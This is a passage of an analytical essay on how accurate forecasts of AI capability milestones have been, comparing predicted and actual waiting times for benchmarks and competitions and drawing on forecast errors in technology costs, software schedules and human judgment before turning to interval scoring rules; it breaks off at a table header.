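The table compares their median forecasts with the results Epoch AI reports, and includes the straight-line ratios. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code each system starts with, and a score of 1 matches the level human experts reached.

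| Benchmark | Task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Over 1 |

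AI reached the forecast scores for four benchmarks within the year and missed the fifth. The typical ratio is about 0.94, which is very good for a group of medians. But a year is short, and the benchmarks all partly measure how good that year's models were in general.

Several of the ratios are uncertain. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the slope compares scores from what are really different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3%, which would make the ratio 0.85. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested two other leading models. If either had scored higher, the ratio would be lower.

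The starting score can matter as much as the result. AI Digest raised its starting figure for SWE-bench from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, when it added results for OpenAI's o3 model. Some respondents still used the old figure. The straight-line ratio is 1.8 with a starting score of 71.7%, but 1.3 with 55%.

Progress on FrontierMath has been uneven. The best score rose from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release, when OpenAI announced o3, and then took a year to gain another 16 points. A straight line through the first month's scores would have reached 100% by spring. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before o3 were about 30% below the eventual result, while those made just after it were about 10% too high.

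Participants could also give 80% ranges. The share that contained the result was 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Across all 684 ranges, the share was 81%, almost exactly the stated rate. However, the ranges covered only five results. If Cybench had ended the year at 62% and the other results had stayed the same, the same forecasts would have produced a higher pooled share.

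For what AI would do outside the benchmarks, the ranges held up less well. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Revenue grows by multiplying, so the conversion should use logarithms. From about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, steady growth to $30.4 billion would have passed $16 billion after seven months, a ratio of 0.59. (A straight line would have put it at five months.)

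The survey also asked about three capability thresholds that are closer to milestones than to scores. These were levels in OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be, and the question was whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to create biological and similar weapons. All three rose. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, that would happen about one time in nine, so it's only a faint sign that the forecasters expected the thresholds too late. (OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework before anybody could score it.)

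### Three years ahead

Forecasts from 2022 did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were experts on a subject such as AI or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

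The tournament ran for four months. Participants made forecasts alone, then refined them in teams over several stages, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so every waiting time starts on that date, a month before ChatGPT came out.

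By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI benchmarks or competitions. Besides MATH, these four covered MMLU, a multiple-choice test on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
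| Actual result on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we read each figure as the chance of doing at least that well, the superforecasters' 80% ranges missed three of the four outcomes, each time because AI reached the result before their 10% point. The experts' ranges missed only the Olympiad. The four outcomes aren't independent, though, because the same language models produced most of them.

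The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so general forecasting skill doesn't explain the gap between them on AI. Both groups expected too much of clean energy, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Superforecasters predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their errors on AI and clean energy ran in opposite directions, so a correction learned from one field would have made forecasts in the other worse.

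The Olympiad question is the most useful here because it asked for a date. The median expert expected AI to win gold in about 2030, and the median superforecaster in about 2035. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*). The forecasts had closed 2.7 years earlier.

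| Group | Median date | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | About 2030 | 7.7 years | 2.7 years | 0.35 |
| Superforecasters | About 2035 | 12.7 years | 2.7 years | 0.21 |

(The forecast waits count to the middle of the year, when the Olympiad takes place.)

A range starting at a quarter of the median would have included the actual result for the experts but not for the superforecasters. Each group gave a median and a chance of gold by 2025, and a lognormal distribution with a log spread of about 0.77 fits both groups' answers. Its 10% point is 0.37 of the median, so the groups' own ranges started later than a quarter of the median. The two groups therefore seem to have been about equally confident relative to their medians, and the superforecasters did worse because their median was further off.

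The ratios could also take only certain values, because the Olympiad happens once a year and the wait could only have been 1.7 years, 2.7, 3.7 and so on. The length of the wait depended partly on the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With one more hard problem on the exam, gold might have come in 2026. The ratios would then have been 0.48 and 0.29, even with no difference in what AI could do.

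Participants gave explicit ranges for a broader milestone, which required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game quickly. Hadshar reports medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts. Converted to waits from October 2022, the 90% ranges run from 0.33 to 2.6 times the median for the superforecasters and from 0.27 to 3.3 times the median for the AI experts. Those multiples are close to the clinical ones, but the clinical band is meant to hold only 80% of outcomes, so the forecasters' ranges were somewhat narrower than the clinical rule would give at 90%.

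Working in teams reduced some of the disagreement among forecasters but didn't establish who was right. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for this milestone shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%.

The two sets of results don't establish that errors grow faster than the forecast wait, even though typical ratios fell from near 1 for a one-year wait to about a third or less for longer ones. The 2025 survey attracted people who follow AI closely and had already seen the surprises of 2023 and 2024, which the tournament's forecasters had not seen. The forecasts from researchers who repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 were also far too late, so 2022 may have been a bad year in which to forecast AI.

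### Misses on the slow side

Most of the errors so far have been in one direction, but an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus produced errors in both. The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for the tournament, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell within the site's combined forecast in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

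The forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, much like those of Hamill's three students, so the answers showed no bias when taken together.

Prieto also noticed that when a forecast was too bullish, it tended to be far too bullish. The true value fell below the forecast's 10% point more often than it fell between the 10% point and the median. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall between those points four times as often as below the 10% point. Each time the value fell below the 10% point, a milestone that the forecast had given a 90% chance of arriving by the date hadn't arrived, so the late end of the range of arrival dates was too early.

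It is less clear how much this applies to AI capabilities. The largest errors in forecasting computing power came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters of benchmark scores don't face that particular risk. But a chip shortage could also delay a capability milestone, and a forecast based only on how quickly scores had been rising would not account for that.

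Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but mostly compared questions of less than a year with questions of about two years. This somewhat supports using one pair of multiples over short horizons, but it can't show whether the same pair works over ten years.

Metaculus published a more favourable analysis of 88 AI questions with numerical answers, including questions from outside the tournament. It scored forecasts by averaging the squared error in the forecast probability over every possible threshold, so lower scores are better. The site's community forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed values, which shows that the forecasts contained real information. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the analysis, says in the discussion below it that the community was overconfident on the questions where it did worst, meaning that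 its ranges there were too narrow.

A few Metaculus questions ask for a date directly, which avoids the conversion from scores. One, qumeric's *AI wins IOI gold medal* (2022), is about the programming counterpart of the mathematics Olympiad. The community's date was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved on 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. Calculating the ratio of actual to forecast wait requires knowing when the community settled on that date. If it settled when the question opened in September 2022, the ratio is about 0.74. If it settled in November 2024, the forecast wait was one year, the actual wait was about two months, and the ratio is 0.18.

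### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI timelines researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published ten predictions in mid-January 2026. In each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions as of 13 August, with the help of two AI models, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

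| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film good enough for a festival | Not met |
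| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper for a top journal | Met in spirit |

Her overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. If that means 1.3 to 1.5 times the expected pace, the ratio of actual to predicted time is between 0.67 and 0.77.

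The shape of the distribution determines whether the ten results support this. Counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, AI had done four of the ten tasks after seven months of an eleven-and-a-half-month forecast. With a constant hazard, a task with an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year has a 62% chance by mid-August, and one with a 20% chance has a 13% chance. Across all ten tasks, the expected number done by then is 3.8, so four is about on schedule. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to time (a Weibull with k = 2), the expected number is 2.6, so four looks early.

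Cotra presumably expected the hazard to rise during the year as models improved. Even then, four arrivals instead of the expected 2.6 would be unremarkable if the ten tasks were independent. Her impression by area was that mathematics was well ahead, games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. The 2016 milestones were similarly uneven.

She adds that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In the wedding example, each part of the job is within reach of some existing system, but she thinks poor reliability and judgment would cause serious trouble in a real project of that size.

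### How the arrival times spread out

The dated results give six ratios of observed to forecast time. Two are for the same event, Olympiad gold (0.21 and 0.35), and the others are for the four benchmarks on which AI reached the forecast score (0.57, 0.74, 0.94 and 0.96). A seventh ratio, for SWE-bench, is known only to be above 1.

The errors in time are lopsided. The four benchmark milestones arrived between about two weeks and five months early, and the Olympiad gold arrived five years earlier than the experts forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. The one late milestone would be about nine months late if progress follows a straight line, and nearly two years late if it follows an S-curve that levels off at 90%. At worst, it would never arrive. This small sample therefore has only one late case, and how late it is depends on the assumed curve.

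Small changes to the threshold also shift the date by very different amounts.

| Easier threshold | Harder threshold | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 5% | FrontierMath, 20% | None, o3 passed both at once |
| FrontierMath, 20% | FrontierMath, 40% | About a year |
| Five of six Olympiad problems, July 2025 | All six problems, July 2026 | One year |
| Finish a Pokémon game over several months, May 2026 | Finish one in about 50 hours, June 2026 | About a month |

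The first three rows come from Epoch AI and Planned Obsolescence. The last row compares two versions of the game, so its gap is approximate. A forecaster who counted scores of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on FrontierMath as four milestones would get all four arrival dates from a single announcement.

Benchmark designers want tests that current models mostly fail but can at least start on, because a test can't distinguish between models if they all pass or all score zero. FrontierMath began at 2%, and OSWorld and Cybench were at 24.5% and 35% when the survey started. Benchmarks are therefore not a random sample of the things AI might do, and the waits for most of their thresholds are short. We can learn a lot from these waits about forecasts of one to three years, but very little about forecasts of twenty.

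This selection biases the ratio only if forecasters overlook it, and some evidently did. Epoch AI read forecasters' explanations for their Cybench predictions and found that many had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although that comparison covered every subject and the rule benefited from questions about things that change slowly.

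Effort is another source of selection. Companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and SWE-bench was often the first result Anthropic listed when it announced a new model. Angry Birds got no such attention. Surveys and news reports soon drop tests like it, so they leave out the long waits for AI to succeed at them.

### An audit of the record

Collecting more benchmark results may not solve this problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a larger collection and use it to forecast capability milestones from past events, but concluded that the forecast would need too many strong assumptions and wrote an audit of the evidence instead.

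His record runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events. He wanted to relate the computing power used in training to the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR measures task length by timing skilled people. Only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon.

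The gaps are worse than random ones because every closed system from 2026 in the record lacks an estimate of training compute. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases would therefore describe older models from a few companies, and a forecaster would be extending it to the kind of system for which the data are missing.

Costa also found that a new version of a benchmark can change its scale. METR revised its set of tasks, and seven systems have results on both versions. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend that doubles every six months on the old tasks would double every five months on the new ones. If someone forecast the old trend perfectly but checked it against the new version, the milestone would seem to arrive after 83% of the forecast wait. With only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from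 almost no change of scale to nearly twice the estimated change. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take around 31 systems.

When a benchmark is revised more heavily, how gains on the old and new versions compare can depend on the units. Across six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gains on the two tests were almost equal in log odds, but a gain of 10 percentage points on MMLU went with a gain of about 13 on MMLU-Pro. Choosing between a straight line and an S-curve would change the conclusion here, though it made little difference for Cybench.

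The results also depend heavily on one source. Of the 71 events in the audit that report a substantive measurement, 52 come from METR's time horizon work. Costa calculates that this is about as concentrated as having 1.85 equally important sources. If METR's tasks suit language models better than most real work does, all 52 measurements share that error, and more measurements from the same programme won't reveal it.

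He chose the 62 systems for his own analysis and doesn't claim they represent the whole field, so the percentages could differ in another collection. Companies may also hold much fuller private records. He advises people to keep forecasting, but to state the exact version of the test, the tools and computing budget allowed, and the rule for checking the forecast later. Anyone calibrating multiples also needs the date on which each forecaster gave their median.

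## Forecast errors in technology, software projects and human judgment

There are so few independent AI outcomes that evidence about how wide a range should be has to come partly from other fields. Technology prices, software schedules and people's answers to quiz questions all have larger records of forecasts and results. None of them closely resembles an AI milestone, so each can provide only part of the evidence for setting a range.

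### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a very simple rule would have predicted the falling costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer. The rule has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the cost in each year, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line.
2. Average the last five yearly changes.
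3. Extend that average from the latest cost.

They applied the rule from every possible starting year, using only the data available at that point, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later.

They put a range around each forecast by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's change is the technology's long-run average change (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. In the basic version, the variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

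The first term, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. If the drift is estimated from five years of past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the misjudged drift accounts for 80% of the variance.

Whether fixed multiples work depends on how much of the error comes from shocks and how much from a misjudged rate. If shocks were the only problem, the typical error would grow with the square root of the horizon, and a longer wait would need a narrower range relative to its length. If the main problem is a misjudged rate, the error grows in proportion to the horizon, as fixed multiples assume. Fixed multiples therefore suit forecasts whose horizon is longer than the history they are based on. Most AI benchmarks have only a few years of scores, so the assumption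 may hold better for them than for solar panels.

The average squared error was about twice what the basic formula predicted, because good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, and the remaining differences between the errors and the predicted distribution were small enough to be due to chance. They tested the whole distribution and did not report a coverage figure, but the match implies that 80% ranges would have contained roughly 80% of the results.

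That result probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit these same errors. They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, since they come from only 53 series.

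### From a cost to a waiting time

You can turn a cost curve into a date forecast by choosing a target price. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. A target 63% below today's price is one unit lower on a natural log scale, so the median forecast is that prices will reach it in ten years. The 10% and 90% points are the dates when the price has a 10% and a 90% chance of being below the target, according to the corrected model. The table repeats the calculation for other waits and for transistors, using the drift and shocks that Farmer and Lafond report.

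| Technology | Years of past changes | Median wait | Early multiple | Late multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 33 | 5 years | 0.37 | 3.9 |
| Solar panels | 33 | 10 years | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| Solar panels | 33 | 20 years | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Solar panels | 5 | 10 years | 0.33 | None |
| Transistors | 37 | 10 years | 0.75 | 1.4 |

(Prices fluctuate, so the first dip below the target comes sooner. Counting first dips shortens solar's ten-year median to about eight years, but the multiples of that median are almost the same, 0.45 and 2.7.)

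Solar's range is much wider than the transistor's because its shocks are larger relative to its yearly progress. A forecaster with only five years of solar prices can't be 90% sure that the long-run price is falling, so the range has no latest date.

But the difference between solar and transistors is larger than usual. Technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit puts K at about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. When shocks grow along with the rate of improvement, their effects on waiting times mostly cancel out. This somewhat supports pooling ratios from fast and slow fields.

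These calculations assume a known target, but nobody knows how far along the trend an AI milestone lies. A forecaster may know how quickly robots are improving and still not know how good one has to be to fold laundry in a shop. If the solar target were uncertain too, with a standard deviation of half a unit on the logarithmic scale, the ten-year median would stay the same, but the multiples would change from 0.44 and 3.0 to 0.25 and 3.2. The new multiples are close to the clinical pair only because of the half unit chosen here. More generally, an unknown threshold moves the early edge much more than the late one, because other errors have had little time to build up by then.

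The direction of the errors doesn't carry over. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the technologies had records that long.

### Adding production data or experts

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested whether knowing a technology's future production improves forecasts of its cost. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Across 51 technologies, forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than those that extended the cost trend over time, even though they used the actual future production figures. The two methods also tended to miss in the same direction on the same technologies. Production usually grew at a steady rate, so cumulative production added little information beyond the date. Forecasts of AI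 based on computing power could likewise improve little on extending the trend over time, for as long as computing power grows steadily.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checked expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies against actual 2019 costs. Ranges from models of cost trends based on time or production contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were also generally narrower than the models'.

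Both methods underestimated progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The paper also notes that the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and that the technologies were related. Such corrections can be large for wind power, where by 2020 experts expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

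The long hindcasts tended to predict too much progress and the recent energy forecasts too little, so a correction for bias has to come from AI forecasts themselves. The width of the range is easier to estimate from other fields, and the energy results suggest basing it on past errors rather than on the experts' own ranges.

### Software schedules

Software estimates already forecast a duration, so they need no conversion. The best-known range for them is the cone of uncertainty, which the software engineer Barry Boehm introduced. The cone is widest at the start of a project, when an estimate is likely to be within a factor of four of the outcome. In an example from *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a project that will take one year might get an early estimate of anywhere from three months to four years.

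This gives multiples of 0.25 and 4, but "likely" isn't a specific probability. If it means 80%, the matching lognormal has a log spread of 1.08. The same chapter points out that the cone's symmetry is odd, because software projects run late much more often than they finish early.

*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) compared the cone with project records from Landmark Graphics, a software company. The ratio of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, which supports the cone's use of multiples. But the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects, although the cone implies that it should narrow.

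Whether a cone appears depends partly on which duration you measure. A new estimate of a project's total length can't be shorter than the time already spent, so when a project is 80% complete, its actual total length can be at most 1.25 times the latest estimate. That part of the narrowing would occur even if forecasters had no skill. The ratio of the actual time remaining to the estimated time remaining has no such limit. For an AI milestone, only the time remaining matters, and nobody can say whether the work is 80% complete.

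The Landmark data cover 882 estimates for 121 completed projects, but *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) notes that they also leave out cancelled projects. A cancelled project corresponds to a milestone that never arrives, so the late end of any range fitted to these data will be too early.

Planned durations are also poor estimates of the median. Little cites an industry report in which only 20% of projects finished by their originally planned date. If those plans were median forecasts, half the projects would have. With a log spread of 0.5, the 80% range is 0.53 to 1.9 times the median duration. But if the planned duration is the 20th percentile, the true median is 1.5 times the plan, and the range is 0.8 to 2.9 times the plan. The right multipliers for a published AI date therefore depend on whether it was a median or a target.

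A software project also has a team, a budget and a manager who can drop features to meet a deadline. Some AI milestones are similar, such as a benchmark score that a company has decided to reach. Others, such as playing Angry Birds, may have no one working on them. Software schedules are better evidence about the first kind, though a forecaster outside the company still doesn't know its plan.

### Ranges from human judgment

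In experiments on overconfidence, people usually estimate quantities they don't know exactly. In Alpert and Raiffa's version, described in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), each person gave a low estimate, which they saw a 25% chance of the truth being below, and a high estimate, which they saw a 25% chance of the truth being above. The right answer should fall between the two half the time, and the experimenters could count how often it did.

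People's ranges are usually much too narrow. In a dissertation on the subject, Haran writes that people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer about half the time, and that this kind of overconfidence is the hardest to correct.

Expertise doesn't necessarily make ranges better calibrated. In one experiment, IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, both gave 90% ranges for questions about the IT industry and about the university. Experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. An AI researcher's median may therefore deserve more trust than an outsider's without justifying narrower multiples.

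How people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the truth. When people gave an 80% range as a single answer, it contained the truth 39% of the time. This rose to 57% when they gave each end separately, as a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, although the two requests are logically equivalent.

A four-step method did better still. Experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. In the study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges obtained this way contained the truth 68% of the time, which left overconfidence of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

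If forecast errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a hit rate shows how much to widen a range. A centred range on a bell curve extends about 1.00 standard deviations each way to hold 68% of outcomes and 1.28 to hold 80%, so a 68% range has to be 1.28 times as wide to hold 80%. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means raising the low and high multiples of the median to the power 1.28. The table applies this correction to 0.5 and 1.9, the typical multiples that AI researchers stated in 2016.

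| Method of asking | Hit rate of 80% ranges | Power | Corrected multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 68% | 1.3 | 0.41 and 2.3 |
| Each end separately | 57% | 1.6 | 0.32 and 2.8 |
| One range | 39% | 2.5 | 0.18 and 5.0 |

The middle row is the most natural choice for the 2016 survey, because the researchers who gave ranges named dates for three probabilities, which is closest to giving each end separately. But we mostly can't tell from the experiments whether AI forecasters need the correction. In both the 2016 survey and AI Digest's 2025 survey, outcomes have so far fallen within the stated ranges at least as often as they should, so stretching the ranges would have made them too wide.

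People who know that their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them, and nobody can tell by how much. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) therefore proposes deliberately starting with the procedure that gives ranges that are too narrow, then widening those. Fixed multiples also avoid correcting a forecaster's range twice, because they start from the median alone.

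Unlike the answers to quiz questions, which already exist and rarely affect one another, AI milestones can arrive early or late together.

### Language models as forecasters

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, and researchers have now measured the models' errors in predicting dates. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, 2,755 of which asked for a date. They tested six models, none of them still current, and scored each on advances made public after its training data ended.

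Every model's dates were too late on average. The median error ranged from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Both models' training data ended before the first advance in the collection, so waiting times can be estimated for them.

| Model | End of training data | Average predicted date | Average actual date | Ratio of average waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | July 2025 | February 2025 | 0.74 |
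| GPT-4o | October 2023 | February 2028 | February 2025 | 0.31 |

These ratios resemble those of the human forecasters who expected too little of AI, but part of the lateness arises because the collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so every advance on which Wu and colleagues scored it arrived within about seven months of that date. If 100 possible advances each had a median wait of 24 months and a constant hazard, about 18 would arrive within seven months, and only those would enter the test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a median of 24 months for each would be at least 17 months too late on all 18.

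The same problem affects a comparison in which one fixed date beat every model. The date was the average of the actual dates, which no forecaster would have known beforehand.

Other results are harder to explain away. The models' answers clustered on a few dates, much as people's answers cluster on round numbers. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances, and told the people to skip any they recognized. The people gave more accurate dates, with a score equivalent to an error of about four months, compared with six for GPT-4o.

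Wu and colleagues asked one question about an event that was still in the future. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. A model reached that score in May, earlier than any of the forecasts. This is only one case, but it doesn't have the selection problem.

Each date question asked for a single month, so the answers give no range to calibrate. They are mainly a warning against using a language model's date as the median of a multiplicative band without first checking the model's record on a set of events that includes late arrivals and failures.

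### The multiples side by side

The table lists the 80% multiples that each field implies. The software rows depend on an assumed probability or spread, and the human judgment rows depend on the 2016 researchers' ranges.

| Field | Basis | Early multiple | Late multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology costs | Transistors, ten-year median | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Technology costs | Solar panels, ten-year median | 0.44 | 3.0 |
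| Technology costs | Solar panels, uncertain target | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Software schedules | Boehm's cone, read as an 80% range | 0.25 | 4 |
| Software schedules | Multiples of the plan, if 20% finish on time and the log spread is 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Human judgment | Correction for the four-step method | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| Human judgment | Correction for giving each end separately | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| Human judgment | Correction for giving one range | 0.18 | 5.0 |
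| Language models | Single dates only | None | None |

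## Scoring ranges against what happened

The multiples from other fields run from 0.75 and 1.4 at the narrowest to 0.18 and 5.0 at the widest, so choosing among them requires a way to score a range once the outcome is known. Coverage isn't enough on its own, because a forecaster can get it right without knowing anything. For example, a forecaster could reach 80% coverage by giving eight of every ten milestones a range of zero to a million years, and the other two a one-minute range that will almost certainly miss.

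Checking average width as well as coverage can still favor the wrong ranges. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) simulated a series whose volatility kept changing and tested three methods for making 95% ranges, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79, shrank its range to a single point just when the outcome was most uncertain. The ranges taken from the true distribution were the best forecasts, although they were slightly wider, averaging 4.00.

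### Why honesty gives the best interval score

The interval score penalizes both width and misses, and lower is better. For a range meant to contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, the score is the range's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome missed it. An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each year by which the outcome misses the range adds as much to the score as ten years of width. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

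A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The factor of ten makes the interval score proper. Starting your range slightly earlier always widens it, but reduces the penalty by ten times the added width if the milestone arrives before the range begins. This improves your expected score if you think the chance of such an early arrival is above 10%, and worsens it if you think the chance is lower. Your expected score is therefore best when the range starts at your real 10% point and, by the same reasoning, ends at your 90% point.

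If the penalty for each missed year were only twice the penalty for a year of width, the break-even chance would be 50%, and the best strategy would be to give the median as both ends of the range, however unsure you were.

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, applies this reasoning to one point at a time. For a forecast x of the point with probability α below it, and an actual wait t, the loss is:

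- α(t − x) if the milestone arrives after x
- (1 − α)(x − t) if it arrives before x

If the 10% point is five years, an arrival at eight years gives a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and an arrival at three years gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The interval score is the sum of the losses for the two ends of a range, multiplied by 2/α.

Forecasters often give a median and several ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score, which COVID-19 forecasters used for this purpose. With a median m and K ranges, it is

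[½|t − m| + the sum of (α/2 × interval score) over the ranges] / (K + ½)

As the number of evenly spaced ranges grows, this approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which judges a whole distribution. To calculate the CRPS, you take the forecast probability of arrival by each date, subtract 1 if the milestone had arrived by then and 0 if it hadn't, square the result, and add up the squares over all dates. Each square is the Brier score for that date's forecast. If the forecast is a single date, the CRPS is the error in years.

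### The Putnam forecast in years and in logs

In the 2016 survey, the median answers for the Putnam milestone were 15 years for a 10% chance, 35 years for a 50% chance and 55 years for a 90% chance. Only 18 people answered this question, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists their answers in more detail. A quarter of the respondents gave 11.2 years or less for a 50% chance, and one gave 1,000 years.

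The actual wait was about 9.5 years. Counting to the last of the 12 solutions doesn't change this, because Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* dates the final ones to the days after the exam. The table shows scores for four 80% ranges around the same 35-year median. These scores, and the comparisons in the rest of this section, are new calculations from the published forecasts.

| Range | Early and late edge | Interval score in years | Interval score in logs |
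|---|---|---|---|
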